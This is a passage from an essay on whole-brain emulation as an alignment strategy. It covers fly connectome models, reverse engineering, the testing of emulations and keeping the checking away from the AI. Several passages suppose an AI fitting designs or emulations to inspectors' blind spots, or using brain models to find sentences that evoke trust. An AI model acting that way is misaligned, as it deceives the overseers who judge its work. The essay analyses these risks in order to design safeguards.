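An AI could also use human brain organoids, which are small lumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory. A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* suggests recording a living organoid, then slicing and scanning it to see whether a simulation built from the scan reproduces the recording. An AI could repeat this thousands of times and learn how human neurons behave without learning anything about a person. But the organiser of the dialogue points out that an organoid doesn't do anything in particular, so there is no function to test. Another participant worries that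 some processes occur only in a whole brain, so smaller samples would miss them.

### Training the simulation on the circuit's task

Researchers can also infer the unknown numbers from what a circuit is for. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this for the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. Their model had 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They assumed that neurons of the same type shared the same properties, which left 734 unknown numbers.

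The researchers trained the model on scenes from the animated film *Sintel* to estimate how each part of the picture was moving. A second, small network turned the model's activity into an estimate, but it received only one instant of that activity at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. The researchers trained 50 versions of the model from different starting points and compared their activity with the results of 26 earlier studies, none of which had been used in the training.

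The models were surprisingly accurate. Some neurons in the visual system respond more to light getting brighter, others to light getting darker. The typical response across the models matched the known preference for all 32 cell types where it is known. The models also predicted which cells respond to motion in a particular direction. Models with the correct wiring but with the other numbers set at random got most of the light and dark preferences right but did badly on direction. Trained models that had only the average wiring between cell types did badly too, so the models needed both the detailed wiring and training on the task.

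Even so, the task didn't always lead to a single answer. One type of neuron, T4c, responds to upward motion in a real fly. The 50 models fell into three groups, in which T4c responded to upward motion, responded to downward motion or had no preferred direction. Their average errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the models with the direction reversed did only 0.4 per cent worse on average than those that had it right. Measuring T4c in one real fly would rule out the two wrong groups and also settle the behaviour of two types of neuron that feed into it. This shows how a few recordings can correct the rest of a network.

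To find out when the method should work in other circuits, Lappalainen and colleagues also built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, then tried to predict each network's activity from its wiring and its task. The typical correlation between real and predicted activity was 0.85 when the networks had 10 per cent of the possible connections, but 0.38 when they had 80 per cent. Adding rough estimates of each connection's strength raised it above 0.9 in every case. Since real neurons connect to only a small fraction of their neighbours, the method may have a reasonable chance of working in larger brains.

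This method is hard to apply to a human brain because someone has to choose the task. Lappalainen and colleagues knew what their circuit was for because biologists had studied fly vision for decades. They could also get the correct outputs from a film that had nothing to do with what flies want. The same approach might work for the human retina, or for the circuits that keep the eyes steady when the head moves. But nobody can write down the correct output of the frontal cortex. The AI's operators would have to give it a theory of how people think or records of what people say and do, and it would acquire a psychological model from either.

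Models of human language already give a small example. *From cortical and white matter structure to meaning* describes simulations of the brain areas for hearing, speech, vision and movement. In training, researchers stimulate the areas for a spoken word together with those for seeing an object or making a movement, and the networks form circuits that link the word to its meaning. This training task builds in a theory of how people learn words, though that theory is far from enough to manipulate anyone. A version that covered promises or insults would need richer theories.

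An AI might instead work out a circuit's task from its wiring. *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram* (Seung, 2024) did this for six types of neuron in the fly's visual system. Seung predicted from their connections that they help the fly recognise shapes by responding to the orientation of lines and perhaps completing broken contours. These predictions still need testing in living flies. If the method works on human tissue, the operators won't have to tell the AI what any circuit is for. But an AI that used it on the circuits for trust or fear would acquire a psychological model from the scan, which the working definition forbids.

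### Putting the simulated brain in a body

A simulated brain with no input and no muscles can do little, so some teams have connected one to a simulated body. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the fly connectome as the structure of a network that learns to move a virtual fly. It also cites models that simulate a worm's brain and body together, and virtual zebrafish that reproduce the dynamics of a whole fish brain.

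Learning to move a body is another kind of task training, and a network can succeed at it for reasons unrelated to the animal. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by connecting the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and no legs, to the body of a fly. They trained an extra network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The result walked very much like a real fly, but they describe it as biologically meaningless.

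*Jaxley*, a simulator for detailed models of neurons, provides a similar warning on a smaller scale. Its developers built a network around 64 simulated neurons with the shapes of real cells from the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. They trained the network to recognise handwritten digits, a task the real cells never performed, by adjusting about 106,000 numbers. With enough adjustable numbers, a model can have realistic parts and do the required task without working like the original brain.

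Minnick and colleagues connected their simulated nervous system to a virtual body without training, using two fixed rules. One converted odours and approaching objects into the firing of sensory neurons, and the other converted the firing of motor neurons into steps. They ran 20 versions of the fly, with different random inputs, through nine arenas containing 32 odour sources. The flies reached 95 per cent of the sources. With randomly rewired brains they reached 18 per cent, and when the researchers replayed the successful flies' leg commands with the senses switched off, they reached only 2 per cent. A random walk at the same speed reached about 7 per cent. The real wiring clearly contributed a lot, but the steering rules also mattered, and they weren't faithful to the animal. When the neurons that steer a real fly drove the legs more strongly on one side, the virtual fly turned away from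 that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

Commercial claims need even more caution. In March 2026 a startup called Eon Systems announced that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body, and that it planned to emulate a mouse within two years. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model came from Shiu and colleagues' work and that Eon hadn't released the connection to the body, which was the new part. According to *Un experimento revolucionario*, in the Mexican newspaper Cuarto Poder, the map didn't include the real motor neurons, so Eon linked the brain's signals to movement patterns that came with the virtual body. The simulated fly also can't form long-term memories. Cuarto Poder reports that the system reproduces behaviour with 91 per cent accuracy, but this figure seems to come from Shiu and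 colleagues' predictions about feeding and grooming.

By September 2026 people were posting videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. He says that most lack a full loop from the senses to movement, and that nobody has uploaded a fly. The fly in the title had learnt to play only one song and made little use of what it saw.

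With a human emulation, the equivalent mistake would be much more serious. The emulation needs a way to turn the activity of its motor neurons into speech. If an AI trains a network to do this and rewards it for fluent, sensible answers, the network could learn to produce the answers itself. The operators might believe they were talking to a colleague when most of what they heard came from a language model. A translation rule based on the anatomy of the throat and tongue would be safer, because it couldn't produce sensible answers unless the emulated brain did.

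### Copying the parts or understanding the brain

Steven Byrnes, the alignment researcher who doubted in the 2021 discussion that an AI without human models could do much, also doubts that anyone can emulate a brain just by copying its parts. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he describes two kinds of emulation. The source code for the first is a huge list of neurons, their properties and their connections. The code for the second looks like an unusually complicated machine learning program, with named components such as a value function, which estimates how good a situation is. A scan then fills in what a particular person has learnt. Byrnes thinks only the second kind is likely to work, and that researchers will have to reverse engineer the brain to write it.

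He associates the opposing view with Robin Hanson and the researcher known as davidad, although he says he may have misunderstood them. Hanson argues in *The Age of Em* that because brains evolved to process signals reliably, the parts of a cell that carry signals should be fairly well isolated from the rest of its chemistry. Engineers have built useful artificial ears and eyes without copying everything in the natural ones. If scientists can learn how each kind of brain cell processes signals, they can reproduce the whole brain's behaviour by copying all the cells.

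A participant in the dialogue on davidad's plan gives another argument for copying, based on speed. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond faster still. That leaves too little time for chemicals to diffuse much further than the gap at a synapse, so any other fast signals must be electrical. Because voltage differences exist only across membranes, an emulation can ignore most of what is inside the cell. But the membrane contains many kinds of proteins with different electrical effects, and the participant thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that measuring them will be a blocker.

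Most of Byrnes's examples involve things that these arguments leave out. When a mammal suckles her young, certain neurons in her brain fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of the hormone oxytocin. No synapses or electrical junctions link these neurons, and researchers needed about twenty years to explain how they coordinate. In the 2008 model that finally reproduced the pulses, the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that usually receive signals. Someone who knows what the cells do can describe the pulse in a sentence and program it directly, while someone working only from the connectome would first have to discover a kind of signalling that it doesn't show.

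In another of his examples, an animal that feels sick several hours after eating an unfamiliar food learns to avoid it. The apparent explanation is two chemical changes in certain neurons, which begin 15 to 30 minutes after the taste and last about three and eight hours respectively. A researcher who assumes that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would find the data baffling. The argument from speed doesn't help here, because a process too slow to carry a thought can still affect which thoughts come later. Byrnes suspects that something similar makes it easier to recall an idea from three hours ago than one from yesterday. Such slow effects matter a great deal if the emulations are researchers who each work for 27 years of their own time.

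Byrnes also questions whether copying the brain's parts is simpler than understanding how they work. A brain contains many odd components, such as a synapse in the thalamus that joins three neurons instead of two. There may be as many kinds of component to measure as functional circuits to understand. He puts the number of circuits at no more than a few thousand, because only about 20,000 genes have to specify the whole body, including the brain.

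Shiu and colleagues' results count against the strongest version of Byrnes's view. A simulation built from a list of connections, with hardly any adjustment, correctly predicted what the Ir94e neurons do, when experts had expected something else. But the feeding reflex is fast and occurs in an otherwise quiet network, where copying should work best. The failures in the fly models involve an electrical junction, a neuropeptide and constant background activity, the kinds of thing Byrnes warns about.

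Fly vision is an even more mixed case. According to a book Byrnes quotes, the wiring diagram of the fly's motion detector, published in 2017, didn't settle an old dispute between two theories of how such circuits work. One theory, from research on rabbits, is that the circuit suppresses its response to motion in the wrong direction. The other, from research on a weevil, is that it boosts its response to motion in the right direction. Lappalainen and colleagues' best models suppress and don't boost, which agrees with some voltage recordings from real flies. So a plausible mechanism emerged in the models without anyone programming it in. But building them required knowing what the circuit was for, which is the kind of knowledge Byrnes thinks researchers can't do without.

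Byrnes's most persuasive argument is that researchers who don't know what a circuit should do can't tell whether they have measured the right things until the simulation reproduces the behaviour. Until then, they have a bad model and don't know how to fix it. A participant in the dialogue on davidad's plan has a related worry that a project could get stuck in endless adjustment, with close fits hiding bad models.

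However, Byrnes pays too little attention to recorded activity, which lies between single cells and the behaviour of the whole brain. The error in the fly's sense of smell was visible in the percentage of cells that were active, and an AI could have corrected it without knowing that the cells had anything to do with smell. A project with enough recordings might therefore need much less reverse engineering than he expects, though probably still some, especially for slow processes that a few hours of recording would miss.

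An AI can do some reverse engineering without learning how people think. It could work out how oxytocin neurons coordinate, or how the eye detects edges, and still know almost nothing that would help it deceive an inspector. In Byrnes's version of an emulation, a person's beliefs and desires also remain in tables of numbers that nobody can read directly. But the general program would include the value function and the innate drives that shape it. An AI that understood how the human brain produces the desire for approval would have a psychological model of everyone, even if it couldn't read any individual's memories.

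Byrnes wishes copying would work, because he would like a file that runs one smart, kind person and breaks if anyone tries to change it. People who understand how an emulation works could give it a cortex ten times larger and replace its drives with a wish to maximise a company's share price. He guesses that if researchers published their reverse engineering, other people would build brain-like AI within a couple of years. Copying is safer both for keeping the AI ignorant of humans and for what happens after the project succeeds, but he thinks it will fail.

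### Training a network on a person

Some people would avoid the dispute by training a neural network directly on data from a brain. A commenter under Byrnes's post suggests starting with a mouse in a laboratory full of cameras and sensors. Developers would train a network to control a digital mouse until the digital mouse behaved like the real one. They would then train a second network to predict the first network's settings from a brain scan. The commenter says this requires no neuroscience, strictly speaking.

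For a person, the equivalent training data would be a detailed record of what he saw, said and did. A network that learns to continue that record is a psychological model from the start. Like Zanichelli and colleagues' language model trained on a diary, it also isn't an emulation and might invent memories.

The writer Gwern proposes combining the two approaches in *Modular Brain AUNNs for Uploads*. His design uses an AUNN, a type of neural network he devised, with a separate module for each region of the brain. Each module learns to reproduce whatever data exist for its region, such as microscope slices or recordings of single neurons. The modules also learn together to match measurements of the whole brain, such as electrical activity at the scalp, fMRI scans, personality questionnaires and IQ.

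Gwern proposes this design because brain data are scattered. Recordings often come from one animal and wiring from another, and nobody has measured some regions at all. He would train the system on as many people as possible, then adapt it to one person with as few scans as possible. Human brains have a lot in common, so a better general model would reduce how much of each new brain has to be scanned. Developers could also replace the modules one by one with realistic simulations as these became available.

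If this worked, it might make human emulation far cheaper. But it would reduce the scanning needed by using general knowledge about people, which the proposal was supposed to keep from the AI. A system that has learnt to match personality questionnaires can make useful predictions about people before it has seen a scan of the person it will emulate. Leaving out the questionnaires would help only partly, because brain scans of people reading or making choices also contain information about what they think. Replacing the modules later wouldn't remove what the AI had learnt while training them. The gaps in a person's scan might also be filled with the habits of an average person, and the result might convince anyone who didn't know him well.

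The same problem affects brain-encoding models, which predict how a person's brain will respond to a picture, a film or a sentence. An emulation project could use one to estimate activity that nobody had recorded, but an AI could also use it to test thousands of sentences and pick the one most likely to produce the brain activity that goes with trust.

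## What it takes to check that an emulation behaves correctly

An emulation can fail because its software solves the equations wrongly or because the equations describe the brain badly. Checking for the first problem is called verification, and checking for the second is called validation. *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations* (Trensch, Gutzen and colleagues, 2018) defines the terms this way and puts verification first. If a simulated brain area is silent when the real one is active, researchers must rule out a bug before they can conclude that the equations are wrong. Usage varies, though, and Zanichelli and colleagues use the heading "Verification" for tests that compare a model with a living brain.

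### Checking the software

A simulator moves time forward in small steps, and each step introduces a small error. In Shiu and colleagues' fly model, a neuron's voltage decays towards its resting level with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. If the voltage starts 5 millivolts above that level and no signals arrive, the exact answer after 20 milliseconds is 1.84 millivolts. The simplest numerical method assumes the voltage falls at a constant rate during each step. It gives 1.58 millivolts with steps of 5 milliseconds, which is 14 per cent too low, and 1.79 millivolts with steps of 1 millisecond.

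Linssen and Koene (2025) write in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that halving a simulation's time step typically doubles the computation, but that steps that are too long can make neurons fire in synchrony when they shouldn't. An AI could find such errors without any data from a brain by running the same model with shorter steps and more digits of precision, then seeing whether the results change.

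Trensch and colleagues tested how numerical precision affects a simulation. They rebuilt a published network of 1,000 model neurons on SpiNNaker, a computer designed for simulating neurons that keeps only a fixed number of digits after the point, and compared it with the original. Even small deviations in single neurons were detectable in the activity of the whole network. Comparing two programs can also provide some evidence that an emulation is correct when there are no brain data, although both programs may share a mistaken equation. An emulation project could have two teams write separate simulators for the same scan.

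A program can pass all these checks without resembling any brain. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) describes a simulation that researchers at Fudan University ran on 14,000 GPUs. It had 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain. The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show single cells. They also reduced the number of synapses per neuron to an average of 600, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The simulation therefore wasn't a copy of that researcher's brain, however good the code was.

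Zanichelli and colleagues' online definition of a minimal brain emulation would exclude this simulation. It requires a model to include nearly all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of the brain's synapses, distinguish between types of cell and run at the timescale of single spikes. An inspector could check all of this without knowing anything about people. But the definition only determines whether a model counts as an emulation, and a model that meets it may still be very inaccurate.

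### Testing single cells and synapses

A component test compares one modelled cell or synapse with a real one. Researchers inject the same current into both and see whether they fire at the same times. The reference measurements come from cells in a dish or a slice of tissue, and different laboratories can get comparable results even under slightly different conditions. A pass shows that the modelled part behaves correctly in the conditions tested. Applying the test requires only a model of the tissue.

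In *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations*, Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues (2018) argue that an emulation made of correct parts isn't necessarily correct as a whole, because nobody knows in general how the behaviour of single cells produces the behaviour of a network.

The effect of errors in an emulation's parts depends largely on whether the errors are random. Suppose a neuron has 5,000 equally strong synapses, and the strength of each is wrong by about 10 per cent, some too high and some too low at random. The errors mostly cancel, and the neuron's total input is wrong by only about 0.14 per cent. But if a flaw in the scanning method makes every synapse 2 per cent too strong, the total input is also 2 per cent too high.

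Feedback can then make the error much larger. In a very simple model of a network, an outside signal causes one unit of activity, the neurons pass on a fraction g of it to one another, they pass on the same fraction of that, and so on. The total activity is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g).

If g is 0.9, the total is 10 units. If every synapse is 2 per cent too strong, g becomes 0.918 and the total rises to 12.2. At 5 per cent, g is 0.945 and the total is 18.2. An inspector who accepted any synapse within 5 per cent of its correct strength could therefore approve a network that was 82 per cent too active. At 12 per cent, g is greater than 1 and the activity never dies away. Real brains have inhibitory cells and other mechanisms that would dampen some of this growth, but an emulation would have to copy those accurately too.

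Linssen and Koene make a similar point using genetics. Studies of more than 200,000 people have found hundreds of places in the genome associated with scores on intelligence tests, each with a tiny effect. Some of the genes affect how cells maintain themselves or break down dopamine. An emulation that got many such details slightly wrong might pass every component test and still think less clearly than the original.

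### Why an emulation can't repeat its original's activity

An activity test is meant to find errors of this kind by comparing many modelled neurons with recordings from the living brain. Even an excellent emulation, given the same input, would fail a test that required every neuron to fire when it did in the recording, because small differences can grow. If a difference of one part in a billion doubled every 50 milliseconds, it would be about a billion times larger after 30 doublings, or 1.5 seconds. The real rate of growth isn't known for a whole human brain, but there will always be some initial difference because recordings contain noise and no set of parameters is exact.

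Even the original brain would fail a test that required it to repeat its earlier responses exactly, because its neurons respond a little differently each time the person hears the same click. The emulation therefore only has to respond as the brain might have on another occasion. Similarly, a climate model should get the usual amount of rain in April right but needn't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon.

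According to Zanichelli and colleagues, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for emulation suggested tolerating any deviation smaller than the brain's own "noise floor", the amount its activity varies when researchers repeat the same trial. Zanichelli and colleagues see the same approach in *ZAPBench* (2025), a benchmark based on recordings from a larval zebrafish. A model receives 10 seconds of activity and has to predict the next 30, with one measurement per second for each of more than 70,000 neurons. Its score is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between its predictions and the recording.

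Average error has a weakness as a test of emulations, which a single neuron is enough to show. Suppose that in the original brain, this neuron responds to a click with 4 spikes half the time and 8 spikes the other half. Three emulations try to copy it. Let A be the average difference between a response from the original and a response from the copy, B the average difference between two separate responses from the original, and C the same for the copy. Statisticians use these to calculate the energy distance,

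D = 2A − B − C,

which is zero only if the original and the copy produce each response equally often.

| Copy's response to the click | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 8 spikes, equally often | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Always 6 spikes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 or 10 spikes, equally often | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The copy that always fires 6 spikes never matches the real neuron. Yet its average distance from the original is no greater than the average distance between two runs of the original, so a test based only on average error would pass it. The energy distance detects the problem because it also accounts for how much the copy varies from run to run.

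With a limited number of recordings, D would rarely be exactly zero even for a perfect copy. Testers can find out how large a D to expect by calculating it between two sets of recordings of the original, such as Monday's and Tuesday's. If the emulation's recordings are no further from Monday's than Tuesday's are, the emulation has done as well on this measure as a perfect copy could be expected to.

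However, testing neurons one at a time can miss errors in how they fire together. Two neurons might each fire on half of all trials, always together in the real brain but never together in the emulation, and each would still pass its own test. Testers therefore need several measures. Linssen and Koene list firing rates, the intervals between spikes, correlations between neurons, repeated patterns of spikes, and responses to outside stimuli. Gutzen and colleagues say that no single test can validate a model, and that testers should treat the results as a measure of the model's accuracy for a particular purpose.

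### What activity tests can show about a person

An AI could calculate all these measures without a psychological model, because it would be comparing one list of spikes with another. The recordings may still reveal what the person was thinking, but the test doesn't require the AI to work that out.

The same feature makes failures hard to interpret. Linssen and Koene point out that researchers can't yet decode spikes in general, so it can be unclear what a test based on spikes is testing for. If D is slightly too high in part of the temporal lobe, the emulation may have a harmless quirk or may have lost the ability to recognise faces. Someone has to decide whether the difference matters, which requires knowing what the person could do.

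Researchers also have very little human data to compare an emulation with. The implanted electrode arrays that Schons describes usually record up to 1,000 neurons at a time, or about one in 86 million of the brain's neurons. Researchers have much less choice about where to place electrodes in people than in mice. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that single-cell recordings of human brain function will probably never be adequate, for physical and ethical reasons.

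Brain scanners cover the whole brain but show much less detail. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen. A cubic millimetre of brain contains tens of thousands of neurons, and more than 20 spoken words can influence a single image. Testers could add up the activity of the emulation's neurons, work out what a scanner would have shown and compare that with real scans. The largest collections contain about 200 hours of scans per person. The comparison could reveal a brain area that was far too active, but a huge number of different firing patterns would produce the same image.

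Engineers can't test an emulation on the recordings they used to build it. Gutzen and colleagues insist that adjusting a model until it matches the data is fitting, and that validating the fitted model takes a second set of data. Suppose a project has 200 hours of recordings, uses 150 to set the parameters and keeps 50 for the test. If the emulation fails and the engineers use those 50 hours to find out why, they need new recordings to test the repaired version. With a mouse, they could repeat the process on another animal. But scanning has destroyed the person's brain, so every failed test uses up recordings that nobody can replace. A project would need to divide the recordings into many small sets in advance, and each set would provide a weaker test.

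Recordings of other people can help only a little. Gutzen and colleagues note that activity can vary a lot between subjects, so testers would have to accept a wide range of results. An emulation could fall well within the normal human range and still behave like somebody else.

### Comparing behaviour

A behavioural test compares what the whole emulation says and does with what the original would have said and done. For animals, Zador and colleagues have proposed an "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from that of a real one. Zanichelli and colleagues give the examples of an artificial beaver building dams and a simulated fly dodging threats in flight, but say the test is still more of a proposal than a working benchmark. They also suggest judging behaviour by how complex it is, how much of the individual's personality it shows, whether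 it holds up in unfamiliar situations, and whether the emulation can learn over seconds, days or years.

Psychologists have already developed many standardised tests for people. Linssen and Koene recommend using a wide range of them to build a profile of the original person, then checking whether the emulation has the same profile. If the person was dyslexic, for example, an emulation that read fluently would fail this check.

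Some of these tests are easy to score by machine, but others require a good understanding of people.

| Test | What the scorer compares | What the scorer needs to know about people |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop test: name the ink colour when the word "red" appears in green | Errors and reaction times | Nothing |
| N-back test: say when a letter matches the one shown a few steps earlier | Errors | Nothing |
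| Questions about the person's life | Replies with answers written down before the scan | Enough language to recognise the same answer in different words |
| Retelling a story | Fluency, grammar and content | How people tell stories |
| Advice on a difficult problem in the person's own field | The emulation's judgement with the original's | The field, and how this person reasons |

Even the Stroop test involves knowledge of people, because somebody had to discover that the meaning of a word interferes with naming its colour. But that knowledge is fixed in the test, so a program that only times the responses doesn't need to understand it. For the bottom rows, no key can list every acceptable answer in advance, so the scorer needs a psychological model to tell whether an unexpected reply is typical of the person or a sign that something is wrong.

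The original person should take each test more than once, for the same reason that researchers need repeated recordings of his neurons. If he names 45 colours correctly on one day and 51 on another, an emulation that names 47 is doing well. Tests on which his scores vary widely from day to day are of little use, because almost any emulation would pass.

*Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) proposes testing models of human behavior by changing something in a person's surroundings and recording his response. Researchers keep some of these changes out of the data used to build the model, then check whether it can predict the person's responses to them. If the withheld changes are all similar, a model with the wrong structure may still pass. For an emulation, a varied set might include an interruption, a misleading instruction, unexpected bad news and a night without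 sleep.

Zanichelli and colleagues warn that behaviour alone can't show that an emulation reproduces the mechanisms of the brain. They give the example of a language model trained on a diary, which might do well in a conversation about anything the diary covers. Testers can rule out such an imitation by checking that the replies come from the simulated neurons and that the wiring matches the scan. Those checks can't show that the emulation's judgement is sound, so a project would need behavioural tests as well.

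### Why humans are harder to test than animals

Once the person has died, testers can't ask him anything new. If they later realise they should have tested how he handles criticism, they can only look for evidence in his letters or ask his friends. His brain may also have changed between the last test and the scan, especially if he was seriously ill. Some differences between his test results and the emulation's might then reflect those changes rather than errors in the emulation.

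Memory is a particular concern because, as Linssen and Koene point out, missed synapses could erase or distort memories. A person could write down answers to thousands of questions about his life before the scan, but the list would leave out most of what he remembers. If the scan destroyed one memory in a hundred, a quiz on a hundred randomly chosen memories would have a 37 per cent chance of including none of the lost ones. Testers also can't confirm private thoughts that he never shared. If the emulation says he was thinking about his brother while he waited outside an exam hall in 1994, they can't tell whether the memory is real or invented.

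The emulation's own opinion doesn't help much either. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, asked whether emulation could count as genuine revival. One respondent observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about the idea would still express enthusiasm. But an unfaithful emulation might easily do the same. If both kinds are equally likely to say "it worked, I'm still me", the testers learn nothing from hearing it.

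Animal tests can show that the process works for vision, movement, fear and some kinds of learning. They can't show whether it preserves the ability to follow a long argument, notice that a proof is wrong or admit a mistake to a colleague. These abilities matter most if the emulations are going to do alignment research, and any flaw in them might be too subtle to notice in a short conversation.

The plan also requires the emulations to keep working for decades of their own time. Testers could run one for 27 years of its time in a single day, but they would have nothing to compare the result with. People change a lot in 27 years, and nobody knows how this person would have changed, particularly in circumstances that no one has ever lived in. Linssen and Koene expect that being uploaded could itself change someone's personality, needs and goals. They suggest testing the emulation immediately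 afterwards, so that the results mostly show the effect of the new hardware. Testing then is sensible, but it would miss errors that develop slowly.

There may be no particular person to compare the emulation with. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many people. A generic emulation avoids the problem of private memories, but its testers would need to know more about people in general to decide whether it thinks and behaves like a normal human being.

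### How much a pass should count

Even a good test can give a misleading result if most emulations are bad. Suppose that a project produces 10,000 candidate emulations and that 1 in 100 is faithful. A behavioural test passes 95 per cent of the faithful ones and 5 per cent of the others. It will pass 95 of the 100 faithful emulations, but also 495 of the 9,900 unfaithful ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an emulation which passes is faithful is

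(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.16.

In other words, five out of six emulations that pass would be unfaithful. A second test with the same error rates greatly reduces this proportion if it is independent, meaning that an unfaithful emulation that passed the first test is no more likely than any other unfaithful one to pass the second.

| Stage | Faithful emulations left | Unfaithful emulations left | Chance that one of them is faithful |
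|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After one test | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| After a second, independent test | 90 | 25 | 78% |
| After a second, similar test that half of the unfaithful ones pass | 90 | 248 | 27% |

The last row is probably more realistic for two tests of the same kind. Linssen and Koene say that tests of the same ability should give highly correlated results, which is a good way to check whether they measure that ability. But the second test then adds little new evidence, because an emulation that fools one interviewer will probably fool another. Combining an interview with an activity test would be better, since an emulation that talks convincingly for the wrong reasons may still have the wrong patterns of activity.

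The figure of 1 in 100 is an assumption, and it affects the result as much as the tests do. If half the candidates were faithful, one that passed a single test would have a 95 per cent chance of being faithful. A project could therefore gain a lot by improving its methods on animals, where it can repeat the process many times and test it at every level. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, fish and flies partly for this reason. Success with mice would justify more confidence in the first human emulation before anyone had spoken to it, but not in abilities that mice lack.

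The 5 per cent is an assumption too, and it would be far too low if the AI had designed the emulation to pass. An AI that knew the questions could produce an emulation that answered them correctly and was wrong about everything else. Almost every unfaithful emulation might then pass, so passing would be very weak evidence of faithfulness. It therefore matters as much who should apply the tests and what the AI is allowed to learn about them as how good the tests are. Testing also means running the emulation, possibly many times, which risks mind crime.

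Component and activity tests can rule out many bad emulations without using a psychological model, but they can't show that an emulated researcher still reasons well or remembers his own life. Checking that takes knowledge of people, which could come from a psychologist who writes the test questions, the person who answers them before the scan, or a friend who reads the emulation's replies. It doesn't obviously have to come from the AI that builds the emulation.

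## Ways to keep the checking away from the AI

An emulation project could have people or a separate program judge the emulation, and tell the AI that built it very little about the result. This would help keep the AI ignorant of psychology. It would also make the judgement more trustworthy, for reasons *Thoughts on Human Models* gives in its argument about independent audits.

### Why it helps if the maker doesn't know what looks good

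In the transit example from *Thoughts on Human Models*, the AI's makers aren't completely sure they have solved the safety problems, so they first run it in a sandbox on data from an invented city, then on stranger invented cities. Its designs look reasonable, and the AI supplies arguments and measurements to support the designs. The makers must then decide whether to let it design the real system.

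Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more if the AI didn't model people. If it does, the makers would probably not notice that a design had been fitted to their judgement, because that judgement is their only way to assess it. Their dislike of being fooled would protect them only if the AI had learnt that preference correctly and respected it.

This can matter a lot. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that out of every million possible designs, one is good and 100 are bad but would look good to the inspectors. An AI that searches for designs the inspectors would approve finds 101, of which 100 are bad. Now suppose the AI knows nothing about inspectors and searches for designs with short journeys and few breakdowns. If it makes a mistake, it produces an ordinary bad design, which has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of looking good. The inspectors will catch nearly all its mistakes, because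 those mistakes are unrelated to what the inspectors overlook.

Independent checking stops the AI from fitting a design to the inspectors' blind spots, but the inspectors can still miss faults. Neither they nor the AI would catch a crack that takes ten years to form, however little the AI knew about people. An emulation could have a similar fault, such as memories that fade after five years of its own time.

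Kumar and Garrabrant compare the problem to an exam. A student's score is a fairly good measure of what he knows if he has studied the subject. If he has studied past papers instead, the score measures how well he passes exams, so a very high score is weaker evidence that he knows the subject. For an AI developing an emulation, the equivalent of past papers would be any information about what convinces a widow that she is talking to her husband.

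### Training on approval and rebuilding after rejection

Human judgement can shape a design in two ways. In-loop optimisation occurs when the system itself optimises for human judgement or a model of it, for example when developers train an AI on people's ratings. Every training step pushes the AI slightly towards whatever the raters like. Outer-loop optimisation occurs when people inspect a finished result, reject it, and debug or rebuild the system that produced it. The system may have no information about them, but they keep changing it until it produces something they accept.

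Kumar and Garrabrant consider outer-loop optimisation much less worrying, because it happens less often. In the example with a million designs, an ordinary bad design has a 1 in 10,000 chance of looking good. The chance that the inspectors accept a bad design is about 0.2 per cent if they see 20 of them, and almost 10 per cent if they see 1,000. An AI that searches a million designs for ones the inspectors would approve will find the misleading ones almost every time.

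Debugging makes the outer loop somewhat worse than these figures suggest, because engineers repair a rejected design instead of replacing it with a random one. Suppose an emulation starts with ten faults, and the judges can detect only five. The engineers repair each fault the judges detect, so the emulation passes after five repairs. It still has the other five faults, and passing the same tests again would provide no evidence about them. This can happen even if everyone in the project is honest and the AI has no human model.

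The outer loop can also make an emulation perform better but resemble the original person less. If the person was bad at planning and engineers repair his emulation until it plans well, they have made a different person.

Every emulation project needs the outer loop, since somebody has to reject the failures. But a project can limit the number of rounds and what the AI learns from each rejection.

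### A fault with two possible causes

Suppose a project has emulated a retired engineer. He speaks fluently, remembers his wedding and solves any puzzle he is given. But he never starts a conversation, asks a question or begins a task unprompted, although his family describe him as restless. This would be a serious fault in an emulation intended for research, because researchers have to choose their own questions.

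The cause could be a single wrong estimate. Dopamine, a chemical that helps people start actions, works through receptors on the cells that receive it. A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* suggests that a project might not have to image receptors throughout the brain. It could image them in samples from every brain area, learn how their density relates to each cell's shape and type, and use this "Rosetta stone" to estimate the rest. If the estimate is too low for one type of cell, millions of the engineer's cells will hardly respond to dopamine.

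The cause could equally be a reconstruction error. The tracing program may have lost a bundle of axons at a damaged slice, so the dopamine signals never reach the frontal cortex.

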